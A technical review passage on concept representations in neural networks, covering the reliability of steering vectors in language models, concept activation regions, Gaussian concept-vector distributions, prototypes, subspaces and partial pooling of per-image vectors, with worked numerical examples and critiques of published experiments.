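Each Δ*<sub>i</sub>* is a vector for one example, much like a per-image vector, and *s* is an averaged vector. To use *s*, one adds *λs* to the activations, where *λ* sets the strength. The effect on a new question is the change in the model's preference for the positive answer, measured as the positive answer token's score minus the negative answer token's score.

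In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on each question, whereas earlier work had mostly reported averages. They tested 40 datasets on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, both now several generations old. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the questions. Where the typical effect was weak, the questions often formed two clusters, sometimes with effects of opposite sign. An average would have hidden this, as it does for the class with sensitivities of +0.1 and −2.

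Two clusters might mean that the model represents what people call one behaviour as several, which Tan and colleagues suggest as one possible reason why some behaviours are hard to steer. But they also found that the vector's effect often depended on whether the positive answer was labelled A or B, or whether it was "Yes" or "No", even though they had balanced these labels in the data used to compute the vector. The labels explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others. As with backgrounds in photographs, one has to rule out such factors before calling the clusters sub-concepts.

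### When the individual differences agree

If the vectors Δ*<sub>i</sub>* point in many directions, their mean can't represent them all well. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether this explains why some behaviours are harder to steer than others. The experiment used 36 datasets of the same kind and a middle layer of the same Llama 2 model. For each dataset, Braun computed a steering vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions.

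About a third of all test questions moved in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun measured agreement as the mean cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way, and the rank correlations were statistically significant.

He also compared the mean length of the individual differences with the length of their average. If they all point the same way, the ratio is 1. If they partly cancel, the average is shorter and the ratio is higher. It was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable ones. When all the differences have the same length *d*, the ratio is directly related to the mean cosine:

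$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(\Delta_i, s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i \cdot s}{d\,\lVert s\rVert} = \frac{\lVert s\rVert}{d}$$

The differences within a dataset had similar lengths, so ratios of 2 and 4 correspond to mean cosines of roughly 0.5 and 0.25 with the dataset's mean vector. Even in the most steerable datasets, a typical difference lay about 60 degrees from that vector. The mean cosine between two individual differences is about the square of these values, or 0.25 and 0.06, so good steering evidently doesn't require the differences to agree closely. Braun used 500 differences for this measurement. If they were unrelated, the ratio would be about 22, so a ratio of 4 still reflects some common direction.

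Agreement can be low even when the model represents the behaviour in only one way. The two answers in a pair also differ in their label, and in a balanced dataset the label of the answer showing the behaviour varies from question to question. Suppose the behaviour always contributes (1, 0) to the difference and the label contributes (0, 1.73) or (0, −1.73) equally often. The differences are then (1, 1.73) and (1, −1.73), each with a length of 2, and their mean is (1, 0). The ratio is 2 and the mean cosine is 0.5, although the behaviour has the same direction in every example. Calculating the agreement separately for each label would reveal this, because the cosine within each group would be 1.

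High agreement can also be misleading. Braun also computed vectors from prompts that had no appended answer but included an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. The differences for individual pairs then agreed so closely that, in most datasets, a vector from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all pairs. With appended answers and no instruction, most datasets needed about 150 pairs to reach that level. Yet the instruction vectors did not steer the model more reliably, probably because every pair in a dataset contained the same two instructions, so much of the difference was the same whatever the question. Similarly, photographs of cars on one road could have very similar per-image vectors because of the road.

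Agreement is therefore useful for comparing datasets that use the same kind of prompt, but changing the prompt to raise agreement doesn't necessarily improve steering. Vectors for the same behaviour could also differ greatly and still work about equally well. Across seven kinds of prompt, their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, and no kind of prompt was clearly best.

A second predictor was how well the steering direction separates the activations of positive and negative answers. Braun projected the activations onto this direction and divided the distance between the two means by the typical spread around them. Datasets with better separation were easier to steer. When he used a linear classifier's direction instead, even the activations of a hard-to-steer dataset separated with little or no overlap. But he measured this separation on the same 1,000 activations he had fitted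 the classifier to, and with 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of that size. The result is therefore not good evidence of another case where a concept can be detected but the network doesn't use it.

We don't yet know whether the differences in the hard-to-steer datasets form distinct groups or scatter in all directions. Braun rules out a distribution with several peaks as the cause because the lengths of the differences have a single peak in every dataset, but differences of the same length can point in different directions. If half of them were (2, 0) and half were (0, 2), all would have length 2, yet they would form two groups. Clustering the differences by cosine, as one can do with per-image vectors, would show whether such groups exist.

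### Choosing a direction for each input

If a single direction suits only some inputs, one can choose the direction to fit each input. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small set of directions. It clusters the activations of positive and negative examples separately, matches clusters from the two sides, and derives a direction from each match. For a new input, it selects the direction that best fits the input's activations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored on average 9.9%, and up to 23.5%, higher than the best method that uses the same direction for every input. The score is the rate of truthful answers multiplied by the rate of informative ones.

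The method resembles the use of cluster vectors for images, but it selects the cluster without knowing the right answer, unlike the "best-matching" choice in the LoCE comparison. The gain still doesn't prove that the clusters correspond to separate forms of truthfulness. To test this, one would have to compare the gain with those from selecting among the same directions at random and from using clusters formed at random.

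*Learning to Steer* (2025) goes further and gives every input its own vector, in models that process both images and text. The method first computes each vector by contrasting two prompts written for that input. A small additional network then learns to predict these vectors from the input's activations. Similar prediction could also be useful for per-image concept vectors, since a new photograph has no mask to fit a vector to.

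### What carries over to images

The steering results show that an averaged vector can have the intended effect overall but the opposite effect on many inputs. They don't show how often this happens with concept vectors for images. The experiments cover only one model, one steering method and multiple-choice questions, as Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter account of the same experiments. Image networks would differ in several other ways.

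Most importantly, the two texts in a pair share the same question and differ only in the answer, so subtracting their activations cancels most of the context. In a per-image vector, the background remains. Disagreement between per-image vectors is therefore weaker evidence of different representations than disagreement between steering differences. Pairs of photographs with and without the car, made by careful editing, would be a closer equivalent.

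In the steering experiments, researchers also know where to add the vector, because the model's answer depends directly on the activations at the last token. The choice is less clear in an object detector, where a car covers many positions. The detector also outputs both a class and a location for each object. Adding a vector that raises the score for "car" might also shift or enlarge the predicted box, so one should record both outputs.

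Before applying Braun's measure of agreement to LoCE vectors, one should scale them to length 1, as is done for clustering. The average cosine between the vectors and their mean then equals the length of that mean, so anyone who has already fitted the vectors can calculate the agreement immediately. Comparing each concept's agreement with its sensitivities would then test whether low agreement predicts that a global vector will have opposite effects on different photographs.

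## Representations between one vector and one per image

A global vector can merge or miss the groups within a concept, and a per-image vector requires a mask for every new photograph. Several other representations keep more of a concept's structure than a single vector, and most can still score unlabelled photographs.

### Regions with curved boundaries

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, replace the concept vector with a region of the layer's activation space. They argue that a network can separate its classes with flat boundaries even if no flat boundary separates examples with a concept from examples without it. Suppose tigers lie at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). Each class has its own corner, so a linear final step can recognise all four. But the striped animals are in opposite corners, and no straight line separates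 them from the other two. The training data did not include the label "striped", so nothing in training prevented this arrangement.

The problem is less likely in a layer with more dimensions. In three or more dimensions, a flat boundary can divide four tight groups in any way unless their centres lie in one plane. Curved boundaries therefore matter most when a layer has few dimensions compared with the number of groups, or when the groups themselves are widely spread.

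Instead of a flat boundary, Crabbé and van der Schaar assume smoothness. The activation space should divide into a region where the concept is mostly present and one where it is mostly absent, and two neighbouring points in a densely populated area should fall on the same side. A kernel *κ* measures closeness. With the Gaussian kernel, closeness is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the width *w*:

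$$\kappa(a,a') = e^{-\lVert a-a'\rVert^2/(2w^2)}$$

For *N* positive examples *p<sub>i</sub>* and *N* negative examples *n<sub>i</sub>*, the concept density at a point *a* is

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\kappa(a,p_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\kappa(a,n_i)$$

A simple version of the region contains every point where this density is positive. In the earlier two-channel example, 90% of the cars were near cars at (4, 0), 10% were distant cars at (0, 4), and the background was at (0, 0). Whether the region includes the distant cars depends on the width:

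| Kernel width | Density at near cars | Density at distant cars | Density at background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.33 | −0.18 | −0.39 |

With a width of 1, the region has two separate parts, one for each group. Above a width of about 1.9, it no longer includes the distant cars, because the background counts as close to them and outweighs them. As the width grows further, the boundary becomes flat and perpendicular to the difference of means. So a region can fail on a rare group in the same way as a single vector.

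Calculating the density means comparing each new image with every example. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore fit a support vector classifier with the same kernel. The classifier keeps only the examples that define the boundary, and it can give rare examples more weight. In their tests on handwritten digits, accuracy stopped improving at about 200 positive and 200 negative examples, and whole-image labels were enough. One can choose the kernel by its accuracy on held-out examples. One kernel they tried was perfect on the training examples but less accurate than the Gaussian kernel on new ones.

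They compared regions with linear vectors on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of 200 bird species. The regions were more accurate on unseen examples, especially in the deepest layers. On the birds, the regions averaged 93% accuracy in the layer before the output. A curved boundary isn't always necessary, though. In their medical example, a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, they used a linear kernel to detect the five grades of the disease, and the classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate. It makes sense to try a linear kernel first and use a curved boundary only if it does clearly better on new images.

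A curved boundary also makes high accuracy weaker evidence that the layer represents the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that occur in particular classes, such as a loop, which occurs in the digits 0, 6, 8 and 9. A kernel classifier could learn where each of these classes lies instead of learning the concept. One could test for this by fitting a region to bird species picked at random, as if they shared a concept. If this region classifies new photographs as accurately as the region fitted to "white breast" does, the accuracy is evidence that the layer separates species, but not that it represents white breasts. Their permutation test can't settle this, because it only tests whether a classifier does better than chance.

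### What the region score measures

A region has no single direction along which to push the activations, so the TCAV score doesn't carry over directly. Crabbé and van der Schaar define a TCAR score instead, which is the share of a class's images *X<sub>k</sub>* whose activations lie in the concept's region *R*:

$$\text{TCAR}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : a_x \in R\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If 80 of 100 zebra photographs fall in the region for "striped", the score is 0.8. The evaluation measured how well these scores correlate with the share of each class's examples that humans labeled as showing the concept.

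| Dataset | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

They conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. But the test favours TCAR because it rewards a score for measuring how often a concept is present, so any accurate concept detector would do well. TCAV is meant to measure whether the concept affects the output, and a concept can be present often without affecting it.

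In the heartbeat example, the network distinguishes only normal from abnormal heartbeats, and the comparison uses its second-to-last layer. If only a linear step and the conversion to probabilities follow that layer, each TCAV score is exactly 0 or 1, so it can't reflect that some concepts are rarer than others.

A region can still support a test of use, because the concept density has a gradient at every point. In the two-channel example with a width of 1, the gradient points along (1, 0) halfway between the background and the near cars, and along (0, 1) halfway between the background and the distant cars. The gradient thus gives a separate direction for each image without requiring a mask, and these directions could replace a fixed vector when measuring sensitivity. But in the middle of a tight group the gradient is almost zero, so its direction there means little.

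### Whether regions can overlap

The regions for "car" and "truck" come from separate fits, so they can overlap, and a pickup can lie in both. Crabbé and van der Schaar measure this overlap by dividing the number of examples in both regions by the number in at least one. In the LoCE paper, Mikriukov and colleagues object that regions still assume a strict separation, which fails if a network represents some cars and trucks alike. The separation is strict between a region and its complement, since an image can't be both inside and outside the region for "car", but not between the regions for two concepts. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the LoCE paper, names overlap as something that regions can capture.

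A sharp region doesn't show the degree of overlap. Suppose one small area of the activation space contains ten cars and four trucks, and another contains ten cars and no trucks. If the negative examples for "car" include the trucks, both areas will probably still fall inside the region for "car", but the density will be lower in the first. If the negative examples don't include the trucks, the density is the same in both areas, so the choice of negatives determines whether overlap can show up at all.

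A sharp region also doesn't show how quickly a concept appears, because each image is either inside or outside it. Lee and colleagues suggest that a network might change abruptly between glasses and broken glasses but gradually between a neutral face and a smile. Plotting the concept density along a series of images could show this difference.

### A Gaussian around the concept vector

Another option is to keep the linear classifier but replace its one vector with a distribution of vectors. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, tried this in three language models, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Gemma 7B. They used 16 concepts, such as "bird", "island" and "tennis tournament", and had GPT-4o write 5,000 texts about each concept and 5,000 about other things. The procedure has three steps:

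1. Draw 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts at random, fit a logistic regression to their activations, and scale its weights to length 1. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Calculate the mean and the variance of each weight over the 1,000 vectors.
3. Draw new vectors from a normal distribution with these means and variances, keeping within one standard deviation of the mean.

The distribution treats all weights as independent, which avoids having to estimate how each pair of weights varies together. The most computationally demanding step is fitting 1,000 classifiers for each concept and layer.

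Zhao and colleagues hope to capture the many facets of a concept in this way, but every subset comes from the same pool of texts, so the subsets have nearly the same composition. In the two-channel example, differences of means from random subsets of 1,000 cars would nearly all lie within about three degrees of each other. The spread of the fitted vectors therefore mostly reflects estimation noise rather than differences among the examples.

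One can check this by changing the size of the subsets, because only the estimation noise shrinks as they grow. Suppose two fitted vectors have an average cosine of 0.85 with 1,000 texts per class. If independent noise causes the whole difference and its variance halves when the number of texts doubles, the average cosine should rise to about 0.96 with 4,000 texts and fall to about 0.59 with 250. The test with 4,000 texts would need a pool larger than 5,000, since two subsets of 4,000 drawn from 5,000 share most of their texts.

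The published similarities also follow largely from the procedure. Write each fitted vector as a common part *m* plus independent noise with total variance *V*. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the cosine between two such vectors is close to

$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+V}$$

Cutting off a normal distribution at one standard deviation on either side leaves 29% of its variance. If step 3 applies this limit to each weight, the sampled vectors have a noise variance of only 0.29*V*. The cosines between fitted vectors then determine the other two ranges:

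| Pair of vectors | Reported cosine | Cosine expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two fitted vectors | about 0.8 to 0.9 | taken as given |
| Two sampled vectors | above 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| One fitted, one sampled | about 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.86 to 0.93 |

Zhao and colleagues take the high similarities as a sign that the sampled vectors represent the concept faithfully, but sampling close to the mean of any set of similar vectors would also give high similarities. It would also explain their finding that sampled vectors classify texts about as well as fitted ones, and sometimes better, since vectors near the mean contain less noise.

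They also used the vectors to make a Llama 2 model write joyful film reviews when the prompt asked for angry ones. GPT-4o rated the joyfulness of the results from 0 to 10. For this test, they sampled vectors within one, two, three, four and five standard deviations of the mean, and averaged each set before adding it to the activations. This reduced each distribution to a single vector again. All five averages should be almost identical, because the samples lie symmetrically around the same mean.

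The ratings nevertheless differed widely. At one strength, the average vector from within one standard deviation scored 2.98 and the one from within five scored 1.68. Such large differences between nearly equal vectors suggest that the ratings are very noisy. A single vector fitted to all the texts scored 3.02 at its best strength, compared with 2.98 for the best result from the distribution. The experiment is too noisy to support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the distribution gives more robust vectors.

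### What a distribution of per-image vectors would add

Lee and colleagues argue more broadly for distributions, which can show how widely a concept spreads, whether it splits into sub-concepts, where it overlaps with another concept and which images are outliers. They propose fitting Gaussian mixtures to vectors from single images, as in the LoCE work. These vectors suit the purpose better than vectors from large random subsets, which average out rare groups. The spread of single-image vectors still includes background effects and fitting noise, so those checks remain necessary.

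The number of parameters limits how detailed such a mixture can be. With 256 channels, one cloud needs 256 means and 32,896 variances and covariances, but the LoCE test set has only 169 masks per category on average. Treating the weights as independent reduces the total to 512 parameters but loses the information about which weights rise and fall together. Alternatively, reducing the vectors to their 10 main directions first leaves 65 parameters per cloud.

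Scoring a new image takes more thought than with one vector. Suppose the concept vectors have mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*. For activations *a*, their scores have mean *μ*<sup>T</sup>*a* and variance *a*<sup>T</sup>*Σa*. With a threshold *τ*, the share of vectors that would mark the image as positive is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu^{\mathsf T}a-\tau}{\sqrt{a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma a}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean score is 2 above the threshold and the standard deviation is 1, about 98% of the vectors agree that the concept is present. With a standard deviation of 4, only 69% do. But the share exceeds one half exactly when the mean score exceeds the threshold. A majority vote under a single Gaussian therefore always gives the same answer as the averaged vector. The distribution adds a measure of agreement, which can tell a person which images to check.

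With a mixture, the majority vote can differ from the result for the average vector, but it may still outvote a rare group. Suppose 90% of the vectors are close to (1, 0), 10% are close to (0, 1), and the threshold is 2. A distant car at (0, 4) then exceeds the threshold for only 10% of the vectors, so the majority misses it. Accepting any image that at least one cloud marks would find this car, but it would also accept whatever a poor cloud marks by mistake, so the false alarms need to be measured on labelled photographs.

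### Prototypes and subspaces

A prototype is a typical point in the activation space, such as the mean activation of a group of distant cars. It differs from a cluster vector, which is a mean of fitted weights. A new image's score is its distance to the nearest prototype. With prototypes for near cars at (4, 0), distant cars at (0, 4) and background at (0, 0), an image at (0, 3.5) is closest to the distant-car prototype. Choosing the group requires no mask, unlike choosing the "best-matching" cluster vector in the LoCE comparison.

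Prototypes keep the groups separate, and the photographs nearest to each prototype can illustrate it. The method assumes that distance in the layer is meaningful, but a channel unrelated to cars can determine the result if its values are large. Someone also has to choose the number of prototypes and, if the groups come from clustering unlabelled activations, work out what each group stands for. Lee and colleagues describe networks that learn prototypes during training and compare new images with them. This requires changing the network, whereas group means can be calculated for one that is already trained.

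A subspace represents a concept by several directions at once and accepts any combination of them. In 2023, Vielhaben, Bluecher and Strodthoff proposed multi-dimensional concept discovery, which Mikriukov and colleagues list among the methods that find concepts without labels, in this case by sorting activations into subspaces. Once one has a subspace, one natural score is the squared length of an image's activations within it. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length 1 and *b* is the mean background, the score is

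$$q(a) = \lVert U^{\mathsf T}(a-b)\rVert^2$$

A subspace can separate the cars from the background in the case where every linear classifier failed, with half of the cars at (4, 0), half at (−4, 0) and the background at (0, 0). The subspace with the single direction (1, 0) gives both groups of cars a score of 16 and the background a score of 0.

The score ignores signs and can be high for mixtures of groups, which can be a disadvantage. If near cars lie at (4, 0, 0) and distant cars at (0, 4, 0), their subspace is the plane of the first two channels. A point at (3, 3, 0) then scores 18, more than any real car, although it belongs to neither group. A subspace is therefore better suited to a concept that varies continuously in several ways than to one that consists of separate groups, for which prototypes work better.

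### Pulling per-image vectors towards a global one

Partial pooling is a compromise between separate estimates and a common one. Each image keeps its own vector, but the fit pulls it towards the global vector. Mikriukov and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the per-image loss:

$$\gamma\,\lVert v-v_{\text{global}}\rVert^2$$

With *γ* = 0, the result is the ordinary per-image vector, and as *γ* grows it approaches the global vector. They have not tested the idea, but a simple case shows how it would work. Suppose there is only one weight, and near its best value *v*<sub>local</sub> the per-image loss is a parabola with curvature *h*. The total loss is then

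$$\frac{h}{2}(v-v_{\text{local}})^2 + \gamma(v-v_{\text{global}})^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$h(v-v_{\text{local}}) + 2\gamma(v-v_{\text{global}}) = 0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
v = \frac{h\,v_{\text{local}}+2\gamma\,v_{\text{global}}}{h+2\gamma}$$

With *h* = 2 and *γ* = 1, the result lies halfway between the weight the image alone suggests and the global weight. If these are 3 and 1, the result is 2. The curvature *h* measures how strongly the image determines the weight. Raising *h* to 20 moves the result to 2.82, close to the image's weight, and lowering it to 0.2 moves the result to 1.18, close to the global weight.

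Penalizing distance from the global vector would help with the ViT weights that a single photograph leaves undetermined. The loss is flat in those dimensions, so even a small penalty makes the vector match the global one there, if the fit runs long enough. The penalty also discourages long vectors, so a best vector exists even when the fit can separate the car perfectly.

How large *γ* should be depends on why the per-image vectors differ. Suppose the true weights of different images vary around the global weight with variance *t*², and the fit adds noise with variance *r*². The estimate with the smallest expected squared error gives the image's own value a share of *t*²/(*t*² + *r*²). Matching this share to the formula above gives

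$$\gamma = \frac{h\,r^2}{2\,t^2}$$

So *γ* should be larger when the fits are noisier or the images of a concept differ less. If the observed variance of a weight is 5 and noise, as estimated by refitting, accounts for 4 of it, then *t*² = 1 and the image's own value should get a share of one fifth, which means *γ* = 4 when *h* = 2. In practice, one could try several values of *γ* and keep the one whose vectors work best on a second view of the same object.

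With the LoCE loss, a fixed *γ* would pull the vectors of small objects more strongly towards the global vector, because the loss's factor *f*(1 − *f*) gives smaller objects a lower curvature. Other things being equal, the near car in the earlier comparison has about 42 times the curvature of the distant one. If a near car has *h* = 2 and *γ* is 1, its own photograph contributes half of its fitted vector, while a distant car's photograph contributes only about 2%. The distant cars' vectors would be almost the same as the global vector, and the sub-concept would disappear. Dividing the loss by *f*(1 − *f*) before adding the penalty removes this effect.

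The global vector should also come from a fit with the same loss and the same kind of activations, because weights from the original Net2Vec procedure aren't on the same scale as those of LoCE. Pooling can hide the images someone is looking for. A photograph with a tiny object or a damaged mask often determines its vector poorly, so the penalty pulls that vector towards those of ordinary images. It is safer to search for outliers among the unpooled vectors and use the pooled ones to mark objects.

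Pooling doesn't remove the need for a mask. A photograph without one provides no information about its own weights, so *h* is zero and the formula returns the global vector.

Mikriukov and colleagues also propose pasting a single object onto many random backgrounds, perhaps in different positions, and fitting one vector to all the resulting pictures. The vector would still capture what is particular to that object but depend much less on any one background. They expect this to change which sub-concepts emerge and to make searches by context less effective. With eight backgrounds for each of the 3,212 MS COCO masks, the network would process 25,696 pictures instead of 2,382.

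### Matching the representation to the task

The table gives a starting point for four common tasks.

| Task | Representation to try first | What it requires | When to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing one score for a concept | Jointly fitted vector, with the variation between refits | Whole-image labels or masks | Report groups separately if their scores differ clearly |
| Searching for failures and unusual images | Unpooled per-image vectors | A mask for each image | Add partial pooling for marking objects if refits vary widely |
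| Labelling new images | Jointly fitted vector | Labelled images similar to the new ones | Use a region or prototypes if they find more on held-out images |
| Auditing the effect of context | Per-image vectors of the same objects on several backgrounds | Masks and edited images | Fit one vector per object across backgrounds to compare the objects themselves |
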